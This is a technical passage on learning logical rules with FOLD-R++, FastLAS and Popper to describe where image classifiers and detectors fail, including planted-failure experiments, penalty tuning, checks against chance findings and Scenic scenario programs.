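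*Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) proposes a related cost that treats rules as probabilistic and penalises those that are too general. In its experiments, this cost gave more accurate predictions than the description-length method and did about as well on noisy data. It also allows learning from unbalanced examples, which might suit slice discovery, where failures are usually a small minority.

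### FOLD-R++: default rules and exceptions

FOLD-R++ builds rules one condition at a time. Its rules have a default part and an exception part, in the way that people say birds fly and then make an exception for penguins. Wang and Gupta (2021), in *FOLD-R++*, use that example:

```
fly(X) :- bird(X), not ab0(X).
ab0(X) :- penguin(X).
```

The name `ab0` is short for "abnormal". X flies if X is a bird and is not abnormal, and penguins are abnormal. When the goal is to describe failures, the algorithm works as follows:

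1. Start with an empty body and add the condition that best separates failures from successes. Keep only the images that the rule still covers.
2. Repeat until the number of covered successes is at most a chosen fraction of the number of covered failures, or until no condition helps. This fraction is called the *exception ratio*.
3. Swap the two groups. The covered successes become the positive examples, and the same algorithm looks for a rule that describes them. That rule becomes the exception.
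4. Set aside the failures that the finished rule covers, and start a new rule for the rest. Stop when no failures are left or a new rule covers none of them.

To compare conditions in step 1, the system uses this score, a form of information gain:

score = [F(tp, fp) + F(fp, tp) + F(tn, fn) + F(fn, tn)] / N, where F(a, b) = a × log₂(a / (a + b))

tp and fp are the numbers of failures and successes that meet the condition, fn and tn are the numbers of failures and successes that do not, and N is the total. F is 0 when a is 0. A perfect condition scores 0, and worse ones score further below 0.

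Suppose that each of the 100 images shows one vehicle and that the learner has already added "utility bike". The rule covers 19 failures and 31 successes, a ratio of about 1.6, so the learner continues. Among these 50 images "north" scores −0.76 and "south" −0.86, so it adds "north". Now the rule covers 10 failures and 2 successes. This ratio, 0.2, is below all three exception ratios that Collevati and colleagues tried (0.25, 0.50 and 0.75), so the default part is finished whichever one they choose. If the two successes are both small bikes and the ten failures are all large, the learner may return:

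```
hard(X) :- utility_bike(X), north(X), not ab1(X).
ab1(X) :- small(X).
```

The exception rests on only two images, so it could easily be due to chance, but it might mean that the classifier handles small bikes better.

The exception ratio can greatly affect the number of rules and the training time on other data. Wang and Gupta report that on a census dataset, a ratio of 0 led to hundreds of rules and about 10 minutes of training, while a ratio of 0.5 produced 13 rules in about 10 seconds.

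FOLD-R++ greedily adds the best condition at each step and never revises earlier choices. This saves time, but it can miss a good combination of conditions that are uninformative separately. It also has no fixed penalty for each rule, so it may add rules for the last few failures, which may have nothing in common. FOLD-SE-M, a related system, has a setting called *tail* for the minimum number of examples a rule must cover. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) used FOLD-SE-M to replace the final layers of an image classifier with rules, but such a minimum would also be useful for failure rules.

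### FastLAS: the published encoding

Law, Russo and colleagues (2020) built FastLAS, which lets users set the penalty for each kind of mistake. Many ILP systems favour short hypotheses. They note that this tends to produce very general rules, which may not suit applications such as access control. FastLAS takes a user-written scoring function and finds a hypothesis with the best possible score. It first uses the examples to build a reduced set of candidate rules that still contains at least one best hypothesis. An ASP solver then chooses the best-scoring combination from that set.

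These are some lines of the group's input for "urban bicycle", with most of the facts and declarations left out:

```
#pos(s19@4, {hard(19)}, {}, { contains(19,0). shape(0,utility). ... }).
#neg(s32@2, {hard(32)}, {}, { contains(32,0). shape(0,tandem). ... }).
#maxv(2).
#modeh(hard(var(sce_id))).
#modeb(shape(var(obj_id), const(shape))).
#modeb(not size(var(obj_id), const(size))).
#bias("penalty(20, head(X)) :- in_head(X).").
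```

The first line describes a failure named s19, and the 4 after the @ sign is the penalty for missing it. The first pair of braces contains the statement that should follow, `hard(19)`. The second pair, which the group leaves empty, is for statements that must not follow. The last pair contains the facts about this scene. The second line describes a success in the same format, with a penalty of 2 if `hard(32)` follows. The group gave failures a higher penalty because there are far fewer of them and they define the slice.

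The line `#maxv(2)` limits each rule to two variables, and the `#modeh` and `#modeb` lines declare what may appear in a rule's head and body. In these declarations, `var` marks a place for a variable and `const` one for a fixed value, so a rule can contain `shape(V1,utility)`. The last line adds a penalty of 20 for every rule in the hypothesis.

FastLAS returned four rules, according to which a scene is hard if it contains any of these:

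- a large rubber utility bike facing south
- a yellow utility bike facing south
- a utility bike facing north
- a purple utility bike that is not large and faces neither east nor southeast.

Scene 19 contains a large yellow metal utility bike facing south. The first rule does not apply because the bike is metal, but the second does, so `hard(19)` follows and the hypothesis avoids the penalty of 4.

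All four rules concern utility bikes, the type that the group made rare, even though nothing in the classes or examples identifies utility bikes as the problem. The extra conditions, such as "rubber" or "yellow", deserve less confidence. The full input sets no penalty for most conditions, so nothing discourages FastLAS from adding one that excludes even a single success without losing a failure. A penalty for each condition would have favoured simpler rules. The group later addressed this by looking for attributes that many of the learned rules shared.

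The full input also lowers the cost by 1 for each `contains` condition, a small reward that the abridged version in the main text omits. For ImageNet, each condition about the vehicle's type earns a second reward of 1. This second reward is small compared with the 4 points for a missed failure, but it can decide between rules that are otherwise about equally good. It biases FastLAS slightly towards vehicle type, the attribute the group used to plant the failures. For a failure that nobody planted, developers would not know which attribute to reward.

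The group used the original FastLAS algorithm. According to the project's website, *FastLAS*, several restrictions make the first release less general than ILASP, an earlier system, but much more scalable. A second release can also learn predicates that do not appear directly in the examples. Slice discovery does not need this ability, because the hard scenes are already labeled in the examples.

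### How the penalties decide which rules survive

The same 100 images show how the costs work. A missed failure costs 4 and a covered success costs 2. Leaving out the small rewards, these are the total costs with three different charges per rule:

| Hypothesis | Failures missed | Successes covered | Cost at 20 per rule | Cost at 30 | Cost at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 20 | 0 | 80 | 80 | **80** |
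| Utility bike | 1 | 31 | 86 | 96 | 106 |
| Utility bike, north | 10 | 2 | 64 | **74** | 84 |
| Utility bike, north, yellow, rubber | 18 | 0 | 92 | 102 | 112 |
| Two rules: utility bike, north; utility bike, south | 2 | 5 | **58** | 78 | 98 |

With a penalty of 20 per rule, "utility bike" covers all but one of the failures but has a higher total penalty than no rule (4 + 62 + 20 = 86, against 80). Adding "north" lowers the total to 40 + 4 + 20 = 64. Also adding "yellow" and "rubber" raises it to 92, because the rule then misses eight more failures and avoids only two more successes. The best hypothesis is the pair of rules for north and south, with a total of 8 + 10 + 40 = 58.

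At 30 per rule, the second rule no longer pays for itself and only "north" survives. At 40, the cheapest hypothesis is the empty one, so FastLAS returns nothing. A rule is worth adding only if

4 × (failures it newly covers) − 2 × (successes it newly covers) > charge per rule

The left side is 36 for "north" and 26 for "south". A rule that covers no successes must cover at least six failures when the charge is 20, and eight when it is 30. The left side is positive only if more than a third of the newly covered images are failures, so the two penalties also set a minimum error rate.

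This explains why FastLAS often learned no rules on ImageNet at the charges Collevati and colleagues had used for Super-CLEVR (10, 20 and 30). They lowered the charges to 1, 5 and 10 for ImageNet. An empty result may only mean that the validation set contains too few failures from any one slice to justify a rule, so it doesn't show that the classifier has no error slice.

A smaller sample has a similar effect because it contains fewer failures while the charge stays the same. With a quarter of the images in the example, "north" would cover about 2.5 failures and 0.5 successes, and the left side would fall from 36 to 9. A charge of 10 would then be enough to remove the rule. Developers who compare samples of different sizes should therefore adjust the charge in proportion to sample size.

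The penalties can also change how broad the chosen rule is. If the penalty is 1 instead of 2 for each covered success, and 30 for each rule, "utility bike" has the lowest total at 65, compared with 72 for "north" and 73 for the pair. The best setting depends on what developers want to do with the rule. If they plan to collect more training images, covering some successes wastes a little effort, and a broad rule may be better because it includes nearly the whole slice. If they plan to change the classifier's outputs whenever the rule applies, they might spoil the correct answers it covers, so the penalty for covering a success should be higher.

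The group tried several penalty values and chose those that produced meaningful rules. This is easier when the failure has been planted. When the failure is unknown, a plausible rule may be an artefact of the penalty setting, and trying a range of settings gives some protection against this.

### When a relational language is worth its cost

Logic can express relations between objects, which are hard to represent in an ordinary table. However, the rules that the Vienna group selected for repair use only attributes of a single vehicle, so the experiments may not have needed this kind of logic.

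Even a rule about one vehicle has to apply all its conditions to the same vehicle. Suppose a table has one column for "contains a utility bike" and another for "contains a vehicle facing north". A scene with a utility bike facing south and a sedan facing north has "yes" in both columns but no utility bike facing north. A logical rule prevents this mistake by using the shared variable V1 in both conditions, so that one vehicle must satisfy both.

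A table can avoid the problem in several ways. The group's table for FOLD-R++ has a separate set of columns for each vehicle, such as `shape_obj0` and `direction_obj0`. A scene may have up to six vehicles, so a slice such as "utility bike facing north" needs up to six rules, one for each position in the list, unless the table also includes each scene with its vehicles in other orders. A table could instead have one yes-or-no column for every possible description of a single vehicle. The group's five attributes would require about 16,000 columns, which is clumsy but possible. Photographs in the group's ImageNet files can also contain several vehicles, but the rules selected there use only a vehicle's type, so one yes-or-no column for each type would be enough.

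Relations are harder to fit into a table. With the right facts, "a bicycle next to a car" takes one rule:

`hard(V0) :- contains(V0,V1), contains(V0,V2), bicycle(V1), car(V2), next_to(V1,V2).`

In a table with six positions, the bicycle and the car could occupy any of 30 ordered pairs, so the same slice could need 30 rules and a column for every pair. A pattern involving three vehicles could need 120 rules. Relations might well matter for object detectors, for instance if a detector fails when a bus partly hides a bicycle.

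Logic also allows B to include general knowledge. For example, a developer could add the rule that every utility bike, tandem bike and scooter is a two-wheeler. The learner could then return "a two-wheeler facing north" without anyone adding new tags to the images. A table can include a two-wheeler column too, but someone has to work out its values beforehand.

Gaining these benefits requires a larger search. The rule about a bicycle and a car has three variables, one more than the group allowed FastLAS to use. Two vehicles have about 257 million possible pairs of descriptions, even before the learner considers how the vehicles are related, and FastLAS already ran out of time on some classes with two variables. Relations also require more facts, and each additional fact from a tagging model could be wrong.

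The Vienna experiments therefore provide little evidence that learners using a relational language find failures that learners using a table would miss. FOLD-R++, which works from a table, was the most reliable of the three systems on Super-CLEVR. A better test would plant a failure that depends on a relation, such as missing bicycles only when they stand behind a car, and compare a relational learner with one that has only the attributes of each vehicle.

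## Checking whether the learned rules are right

A rule can fit the validation images well and still be wrong about the classifier, because the match is a coincidence or the facts omit the real cause. The clearest test is to plant failures, because the developers then know beforehand which inputs the classifier should get wrong.

### How to plant a failure

Collevati and colleagues start with pairs of vehicle types that look alike. They put the two types into different classes, so that the network has to tell them apart, and then make one of them scarce in the training data. For Super-CLEVR they chose five pairs, listed here with the scarce type first:

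- utility bike and mountain bike
- dirt bike and mountain bike
- articulated bus and transit bus
- pickup truck and sedan
- private jet and airliner

Each scarce type made up 0.05% of the vehicles in the 10,000 training scenes. The 2,500 validation scenes contained all 21 types in equal numbers.

The group trained five detectors on these scenes, and the detectors differed only in their classes. Two had broad classes, two in one and three in the other, and kept both members of every pair in the same class. A third used Super-CLEVR's own five classes, which separate only one pair, dirt bikes and mountain bikes. The fourth had nine narrower classes and the fifth had five classes based on purpose, such as "urban vehicle", and each of these two detectors separated four of the five pairs.

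The detectors with two and three classes served as controls. Both had 100% recall on every class, which fits the earlier finding that scarcity alone does not cause a failure. The other three detectors had nine weak classes in total, each with recall of 95% or less, while all their remaining classes had recall of at least 99%.

| Detector | Weak class | Types in the class | Class recall | Scarce type | Estimated recall on that type |
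|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original five classes | motorcycle | 4 | 94% | dirt bike | 76% |
| Nine classes | urban bicycle | 2 | 80% | utility bike | 60% |
| Nine classes | sports motorcycle | 2 | 86% | dirt bike | 72% |
| Nine classes | specialized bus | 2 | 91% | articulated bus | 82% |
| Nine classes | offroad car | 2 | 92% | pickup truck | 84% |
| Five by purpose | high-speed vehicle | 4 | 92% | private jet | 68% |
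| Five by purpose | specialized vehicle | 3 | 95% | articulated bus | 85% |
| Five by purpose | urban vehicle | 7 | 95% | utility bike | 65% |
| Five by purpose | offroad vehicle | 4 | 95% | pickup truck | 80% |

The last column is calculated from the class recall, on the assumption that the scarce type accounts for every miss in its class. Four of the scarce types appear twice, and each type's two estimates differ by at most five points, which suggests that the assumption is roughly right.

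The nine weak classes correspond exactly to the nine cases in which the group separated a scarce type from its look-alike. The weakness persisted whether the group trained for 80, 160 or 320 passes through the data.

ImageNet has no program for drawing new scenes, so the group selected existing photographs. The training set has 3,634 photographs of 11 vehicle types in five classes. The seven common types have 500 photographs each. Tandem bicycles, mopeds and station wagons have 27 each and jeeps have 53, about 5% of their respective classes. The validation set has 2,200 photographs, 200 of each type. Accuracy was 62.25% for "leisure vehicle" (which includes tandem bicycles), 80.75% for "passenger car" (station wagons), 83.5% for "motorcycle" (mopeds), 85% for "offroad vehicle" (jeeps) and 88% for "van", where the group had planted no rare type.

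This test is harder and closer to practice, because the classifier got about 430 photographs wrong and many of those errors may be unrelated to scarcity. It is also less controlled, because the group did not train an ImageNet classifier with the look-alikes in the same class. It is therefore unknown how many jeeps the classifier would have missed anyway.

### What each system recovered

For each weak class, the group ran Popper three times, using 25%, 50% and 100% of the validation data. It ran FOLD-R++ and FastLAS nine times each, because it also tried three exception ratios for FOLD-R++ and three penalties per rule for FastLAS. Each run had a one-hour limit. In the following table, a run counts as a match if at least one of its rules agrees with the rule the group later selected for the class.

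| | Popper | FOLD-R++ | FastLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Super-CLEVR:** classes matched at least once | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Runs that matched | 14 of 27 | 72 of 81 | 41 of 81 |
| Rules returned | 27 | 268 | 150 |
| Total running time | 9 minutes | 8.3 hours | 28.7 hours |
| **ImageNet:** classes matched at least once | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Runs that matched | 3 of 12 | 24 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
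| Rules returned | 3 | 90 | 408 |
| Total running time | 31 seconds | 0.6 seconds | 6 minutes |

On Super-CLEVR, FOLD-R++ was the most reliable, matching every class in every run when given all the validation data. FastLAS also matched every class at least once, but it matched "specialized vehicle" in only one of nine runs and timed out on the full data for "urban bicycle", "urban vehicle" and "high-speed vehicle". Its results depended heavily on the penalty per rule. With half the data, it matched all nine classes at a penalty of 10 but only three at a penalty of 30.

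Popper missed "offroad car", "offroad vehicle" and "specialized vehicle". By the estimates above, these are three of the four classes in which the scarce type failed least often. Popper's cost function probably explains this, since a rule can lower the cost only if it covers more failures than successes.

The same reasoning explains Popper's poor result on ImageNet. The classifier got 66 of the 400 motorcycle photographs wrong, so at most 66 of the 200 mopeds were failures, and the rule "moped" would have covered at least twice as many successes as failures. At most 77 of the 200 station wagons and 90 of the 200 jeeps were failures. Only tandem bicycles, with up to 151 failures, could have had more failures than successes, and they are the only type Popper found.

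In all 13 weak classes, the selected rules include the type that the group had made scarce. The learners were not told which types were scarce, so this is evidence that the method can find a planted slice. But most of the Super-CLEVR rules add a condition that nobody planted: north for dirt bikes and articulated buses, north or south for utility bikes, rubber for pickup trucks, and large and metal for private jets. These conditions have no known right answer. Several of them recur in two detectors, but those detectors share their training and validation scenes, so a quirk of the scenes could produce the same condition in both.

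One failure in the study was not planted, which made it the case most like ordinary use, and it gave the poorest result. After the first round of repair, "van" became the weakest ImageNet class, and the researchers looked for rules again. Popper returned one rule and FOLD-R++ returned twelve, none of which the researchers considered relevant. FastLAS returned 64, of which 40 named minivans and 17 named moving vans, the only two types in the class. The researchers selected "minivan", but adding minivans to the training data did not improve the classifier's performance on the class.

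### The threshold for a weak class

The first of the method's two thresholds determines which classes to examine. The researchers set it in a visible gap between weak and strong classes, at 95% recall for Super-CLEVR and 86% accuracy for ImageNet.

On Super-CLEVR the gap is clear, because no class scored between 95% and 99%. On ImageNet the threshold falls between "offroad vehicle" at 85% and "van" at 88%. With 600 and 400 photographs in these classes, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so the three-point gap could easily be due to chance.

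A threshold on class scores is also less sensitive in large classes. If a class contains k equally common types and all its misses come from one of them, then

class recall = 1 − (1 − recall on the weak type) / k

With two types, recall for the class falls to 95% when recall on the weak type falls to 90%, but with seven types, recall on the weak type has to fall to 65%. "Urban vehicle" has seven types, and its recall is exactly at the threshold. If the detector had found 70% of the utility bikes, recall for the class would have been 95.7%, and the group would not have examined the class.

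Developers who already have the type of each object can avoid this by computing recall for each type directly.

### The threshold for a rule

The second threshold determines which rules to keep. For each weak class, Collevati and colleagues pool the rules that all three systems returned in all settings, and combine the most common attributes into a simple candidate rule. They keep the candidate if at least 33.33% of the pooled rules agree with it. They say this guards against choosing a rule that depends on one particular setting. That aim is sensible, but the percentage is easy to misread.

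Of the rules for "motorcycle", 79.6% name mopeds, the highest share for any ImageNet class. This share describes the learners' output and is not an error rate. The classifier got at most a third of the mopeds wrong.

The pooled rules are also not independent votes, because the samples all come from one validation set and two runs with similar settings may return nearly the same rules. Runs that return many rules also count for more. For "urban bicycle", each of the nine FOLD-R++ runs returned exactly one rule that agreed with north and one that agreed with south. Because some of these runs also returned up to nine other rules, each direction accounts for only 18% of the FOLD-R++ total. Over all three systems, 27 of 76 rules (35.5%) agreed with north and 26 (34.2%) with south. If one of the south rules had named a different direction, south would have fallen to 32.9% and been rejected.

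The group also uses "agree" loosely. One FastLAS run returned four rules, and the group counted two as agreeing with north and three as agreeing with south. These counts fit the four rules in the published example if the rule about purple utility bikes facing neither east nor southeast counts for both. That rule also allows four other directions.

"Offroad vehicle" on ImageNet shows how much the pooling can affect the result. The group selected "jeep" because 61 of the 100 pooled rules named it. All 61 came from FastLAS, whose scoring gave a small reward for every condition about vehicle type. Popper returned no rules. FOLD-R++ returned six, one in each of six runs, and all six named mountain bikes. FOLD-R++ can negate conditions, so these rules may have meant "not a mountain bike", which would cover both jeeps and pickup trucks. The published counts do not show whether the conditions were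 negated.

If the group had run FastLAS only at its highest penalty, the pool would have contained nine rules, two naming jeeps and at least six naming mountain bikes. Jeeps would have appeared in 22% of the rules, which is below the threshold, and mountain bikes in at least 67%. "Jeep" was probably the right choice, since the group had made jeeps scarce and accuracy on the class rose after it added more of them. But if the failure had not been planted, developers would have had only the percentages to judge by.

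Collevati and colleagues also argue that the findings are reliable because whenever several systems succeeded, they pointed to the same cause. This agreement is partly built into the definition of success, because a system succeeds only if it returns a rule that matches the selected one. Any system that points to another cause counts as having failed, as with the FOLD-R++ rules about mountain bikes. A fairer measure would compare each system's main rule before anyone selects a candidate, and report disagreements along with agreements.

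### Rules that fit by chance

A learner that tries enough rules will find some that look convincing even if the failures are random. Suppose that a classifier fails on 10% of inputs at random, so that no rule describes a real pattern. A rule that covers ten inputs then has a 1.3% chance of covering four or more failures:

P(4 or more) = 1 − Σ C(10, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to 3 ≈ 0.013

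Among 1,000 such rules, about 13 will have an error rate of at least 40%, four times the overall rate, and would look like error slices. The Vienna vocabulary allows about 10,700 rules that specify one to four attributes of a single vehicle, so a search on this scale is realistic.

The most direct protection is to test the rules on inputs that neither the classifier nor the rule learner has used. If developers test each of the 13 chance rules on ten new inputs that it covers, there is about an 85% chance that none of the rules will cover four or more failures again. A rule with a true error rate of 50% would pass the same test 83% of the time. Larger samples better separate chance rules from rules with high true error rates.

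Developers should record each rule's error rate and coverage on the fresh inputs, and compare the error rate with the rate on other inputs of the same class. Coverage matters because a rule may be correct but cover too few inputs to justify a repair.

Collevati and colleagues report neither figure for any of their rules. They could have rendered as many new Super-CLEVR scenes as they needed. Even without new scenes, they could have learned the rules from half of the validation data and tested them on the other half, since FastLAS at its best setting matched all nine classes with half the data.

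Fresh data can also show whether each condition belongs in a rule. To test "north", developers could render 100 utility bikes facing north and 100 facing other ways, with the other attributes varying at random. If the detector missed 50% of the first group and 30% of the second, the difference would be about three standard errors and unlikely to be chance. If it missed the same share of both, they should drop the condition. Otherwise they would add only north-facing bikes to the training set, when the detector needed bikes facing in every direction.

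When no fresh data are available, developers can correct for the number of rules tried. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of rules. With an overall chance of 5% and 1,000 rules, a rule passes only if the probability of seeing so many failures by chance is below 0.00005. In the example with 10% random failures, a rule covering ten inputs now needs at least seven failures, and one covering 50 inputs needs at least 16. Broad rules can therefore pass with a much lower error rate than narrow ones.

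The Bonferroni correction is too strict when many rules cover nearly the same inputs. It is also unclear what number to divide by, because an ILP system discards many rules without testing them. A permutation test avoids both problems. Developers shuffle the labels "failure" and "success" among the inputs, run the learner again, and record the score of its best rule. Repeating this many times shows what scores the learner reaches when the labels are unrelated to the inputs. A real rule should score higher than nearly all of these.

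How long a permutation test takes depends on the learner. On the full ImageNet data, FOLD-R++ took less than a tenth of a second per run, so a thousand repetitions would take at most about a minute. On the full Super-CLEVR data, Popper took 18 to 71 seconds per run, so a hundred repetitions would take between half an hour and two hours. FastLAS needed at least 20 minutes for each run that finished, which makes the test impractical without a smaller sample.

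### A plain error table as a baseline

Before using a rule learner, developers can tabulate the classifier's error rate for every attribute value and every pair of values. In the earlier example of 100 images with 20 failures, the table for single values would show that the classifier got 19 of the 50 utility bikes and one of the other 50 vehicles wrong. The table for pairs would show that it got ten of the 12 utility bikes facing north wrong.

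Super-CLEVR's five attributes have 41 values in total and 552 possible pairs. For the first round of repair, the group selected 11 rules, counting a rule twice if it recurs in two detectors. Ten of them combine a vehicle type with one other attribute, so each would have its own row in the table. The other, for large metal private jets, has three attributes. On ImageNet, all four selected rules consist of a vehicle type alone, and a table with 11 rows would have been enough to show the accuracy on each type.

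When a reviewer asked for a comparison with a baseline, Collevati and colleagues replied that a direct performance comparison was not applicable because other systems do not produce symbolic rules. But an error table gives readable conditions too, with an error rate and a count for each. It would also show whether jeeps or mountain bikes failed more often, which is unclear from the pooled rules.

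The table becomes very large with three or more attributes, can't easily represent relations between objects, and needs the same correction for chance findings. A rule learner is worth the extra work if it finds patterns that the table does not contain, or if it reduces hundreds of overlapping rows to a few rules that still hold on fresh data.

### What people conclude from a slice

When a method groups similar images without producing a rule, people have to say what the images have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well people do this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* They trained a model to detect objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and ran two slice discovery algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, on its results. Fifteen participants looked at 40 slices from these algorithms and, for comparison, at random samples of the model's errors. For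 each group of images, a participant described where the model seemed to underperform, rated how hard the description was to write, and marked which of the 20 images shown matched it.

This produced 180 hypotheses, and the researchers checked each one on new images. They counted a hypothesis as correct if

(accuracy on the whole class) − (accuracy on images that match the description) > τ

where τ is the smallest gap that matters, for instance 20 percentage points. To find matching images they used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a text, and then looked through the highest-scoring images by hand and kept up to 40 that matched. They estimated accuracy on the whole class from 100 other images that CLIP had ranked highest for the class name.

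Participants were more likely to form a correct hypothesis from the algorithms' slices than from random errors. But they were still sometimes wrong, and different people often described the same slice differently. Johnson and colleagues also found no significant association between the number of images in a slice that matched a description and whether the hypothesis was correct.

This last result is possible because the two quantities measure different things. Suppose a class has 100 photographs, 80 of them outdoors, and the model fails on 16 of the outdoor photographs and 4 of the 20 indoor ones. "Outdoors" then describes 80% of the failures, but the error rate is 20% both outdoors and indoors. Checking whether a description identifies a weakness therefore requires counting the successes that match it as well as the failures.

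Logical rules remove one source of these mistakes, because everyone who applies the rule "utility bike, north" to the same facts will select the same images. An ILP system also counts the successes that a rule covers, which a person looking only at errors cannot do. But people can still make mistakes when they simplify a set of learned rules into one candidate. The Vienna group simplified its rules this way, so the resulting rule needs its own test. Johnson and colleagues' procedure would work for this, and it requires only a few dozen matching photographs per rule. With 40 photographs and a true error rate of 50%, the standard error is about eight percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large gap.

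*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) cites these findings in support of tools that let experts test their own hypotheses. An expert can define a slice in words or by selecting images on a map, and the program computes the detector's precision and recall on it. To find slices automatically, the program groups the detector's mistakes and then adds the correct detections that lie close to them. The scores for these slices therefore depend on how close a correct detection has to be, whereas a logical rule's conditions determine which correct predictions are counted.

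### Whether the slice represents the whole concept

Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Is Wrong with My Model?* that a group of inputs on which a model does badly may cover only part of the concept people use to describe it. For example, a slice discovery method might find a group of stop signs in heavy snow at night, which a developer might call "stop signs in snow". If the model does well on snowy stop signs in daylight, that description is wrong, even though it fits every image in the group.

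Their own system, SemSlicer, works in the opposite direction, starting from a concept that the user names. A language model decides whether each text in a dataset belongs to the concept, so the slice should include every example, and developers can measure the error rate on the whole concept. Tagging 6,000 texts for one concept cost between $0.26 and $9.56, depending on the settings, compared with an estimated $432 for human annotators.

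A logical rule has some of the same advantage, because it covers every input with the right facts, not only those near a cluster of errors. But it can miss inputs whose facts are missing or wrong. If a tagging model recognises utility bikes only from the side, the rule "utility bike" will cover only those views, and developers will learn little about the others from its error rate. Before trusting a rule's error rate, developers should therefore take a random sample of inputs the rule does not cover and check by hand how many belong to the concept.

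Yang and colleagues tested whether imperfect tags are good enough to find weak slices. They took 26 slices with known members from four text datasets and used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the true error rates are equal. Seven slices had significantly lower accuracy than their dataset as a whole. Using its own tags, SemSlicer identified all seven and wrongly flagged one more.

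Some of these tags were poor. For comments that mention women, the tags had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of only 42.5%. The toxicity classifier's measured accuracy on these comments was 89.4% with SemSlicer's tags and 87.3% with the original labels, compared with 93.5% on all comments. As in the earlier calculation with random tagging errors, the mistaken tags made the weakness look smaller, but it was still visible.

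The test accepted any difference with a p-value of up to 0.05 and did not correct for making 26 comparisons, so about one slice would be expected to pass by chance even if none were weak. Five of the seven slices that passed had p-values below 0.01. The other two, comments about Muslims and about homosexuality in one of the datasets, had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, so a developer should test them again on new comments before collecting data to repair those slices.

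## Using rules to steer a scene generator

When images come from a generator, developers can use a failure rule to produce more images of the same kind. In 2019, before the term "slice discovery" was common, Kim and colleagues learned rules from a car detector's failures and successes, added the rules to the programs that had produced the scenes, and measured how often the detector failed on the new images.

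### Scenario programs

A *scenario program* defines a probability distribution over scenes, and each run produces one scene. Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2018), in *Scenic*, introduced a language for writing such programs. This is a simplified version of one that Kim and colleagues used:

```
param time = (6*60, 18*60)
ego = Car at -209.1 @ -686.2
spot = OrientedPoint on visible curb
otherCar = Car at spot, facing (-90, 90) deg relative to ego.heading
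require (distance from ego to otherCar) >= 5
require (distance from ego to otherCar) <= 20
```

The first line picks a random time between 6:00 and 18:00, in minutes after midnight. `ego`, the car that carries the camera, is always at the same place on the map. The program picks a random visible point on a striped traffic island and puts a second car there, facing up to 90° to either side of the camera car's direction. The `require` lines are hard constraints, so the sampler discards any scene in which the second car is closer than 5 metres or farther than 20. Scenic also has soft constraints, such as `require[0.9]`, which makes a condition hold in at least 90% of scenes.

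The program does not specify weather, car model or colour, so the sampler draws them uniformly from 14 types of weather, 14 models and the full range of colours.

The example uses Scenic's 2019 syntax. According to the change log, programs now use `new Car` and `Range(5, 20)`, and version 3 added checks for objects that block the view of other objects. Researchers still use Scenic, for example in the driving benchmark in *ScenicRules* (2026).

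### From failures to new scenes

Kim and colleagues wrote four scenario programs and took each through these steps:

1. **Sample.** They drew 950 scenes for learning rules and another 950 for testing them. The video game Grand Theft Auto V rendered the images.
2. **Label.** They ran SqueezeDet, an object detector for self-driving cars that they had trained on 10,000 other images from the game. A predicted box matched a real car if the area the two boxes shared was more than half of the area they covered together. An image counted as correct if its F1 score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), was above 0.8.
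3. **Learn rules.** The learners received the scene's features, such as the time and each car's colour and heading, along with a few calculated ones such as distance.
4. **Refine the program.** The group added the best rule for success to one copy of the program and the best rule for failure to another.
5. **Sample again.** They generated 500 new images from each failure program and counted the incorrect ones.

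The effect of the threshold in step 2 depends on how many cars are in view. With one to three cars, missing one lowers F1 to 0.8 or less, so the image counts as incorrect. With four cars, missing one gives an F1 of 6/7, or about 0.86, and the image still counts as correct.

In step 4, the group added conditions on distance as `require` lines. For model and colour, they narrowed the distribution instead, for instance by listing only one model. Otherwise, the sampler would have to discard a very large number of scenes when a rule is narrow. Both methods restrict the program to scenes that meet the rule, so the share of failures among the new images estimates the rule's error rate on fresh data.

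### Decision trees and anchors

The group used two rule learners. A *decision tree* splits the scenes with a series of questions, such as "is the car closer than 9 metres?", selected to best separate the images the classifier got right from those it got wrong. Each path from the first question to a final subset of scenes is a rule, and the answers along the path are its conditions. Because failures were less common than successes, the group adjusted the weights of the two labels.

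The *anchors* method starts from a single scene x and looks for a few of its attributes that are enough to keep a model's output the same. A set of conditions A is an anchor if

P( f(z) = f(x) | z meets A ) ≥ τ

Here f is the model, z is a random scene and τ is a high probability, such as 0.95. Checking whether a rule reaches τ takes many scenes, and rendering each one would have been slow. The group therefore trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, to predict from the features whether SqueezeDet would succeed. The anchors describe the forest's behaviour, which may differ from the detector's, so the test on newly rendered images is essential.

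Kim and colleagues also tried a variant that uses the detector's internal activity. They recorded which neurons in one of its layers were active for each image and trained a decision tree to find one activity pattern typical of correct images and another typical of incorrect ones. They then split each label in two, according to whether the image fitted that label's pattern, and learned rules for the four new labels. They reasoned that images with the same pattern might share a more specific cause.

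### Results in the four scenarios

The first scenario is the one in the program above. In the second, one car partly hides another at a junction. In the third, three cars merge in front of the camera where the rising sun causes glare. In the fourth, the nearest of four cars is suddenly changing lanes. The table gives the best rule of each kind, with the share of correct or incorrect images before and after the group applied it.

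| | Success rule (correct images) | Failure rule (incorrect images) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x coordinate at least −198.1 (65.3% → 89.4%) | x coordinate at most −200.76, distance at most 8.84 m, model Pranger (34.7% → 87.2%) |
| 2 | 7:30 or later, weather not "neutral", first car at least 11.3 m away and one of eight models (72.3% → 82.3%) | 7:30 or later, weather not "neutral", first car less than 11.3 m away (27.7% → 44.9%) |
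| 3 | first car's red value at least 74.5 and heading at least 220.3° (61.7% → 79.4%) | weather "neutral", 8:00 or earlier, first car's heading at most 218.08°, third car's red value at most 95 (38.3% → 83.4%) |
| 4 | first car one of eight models (89.6% → 96.2%) | first car a Patriot, second a Ninef, third a Baller, and three limits on colour (10.4% → 57.3%) |

These figures measure how well a rule isolates scenes that the detector handles well or badly. The detector never changed. Kim and colleagues say the new images could be used for retraining but report no retraining experiment.

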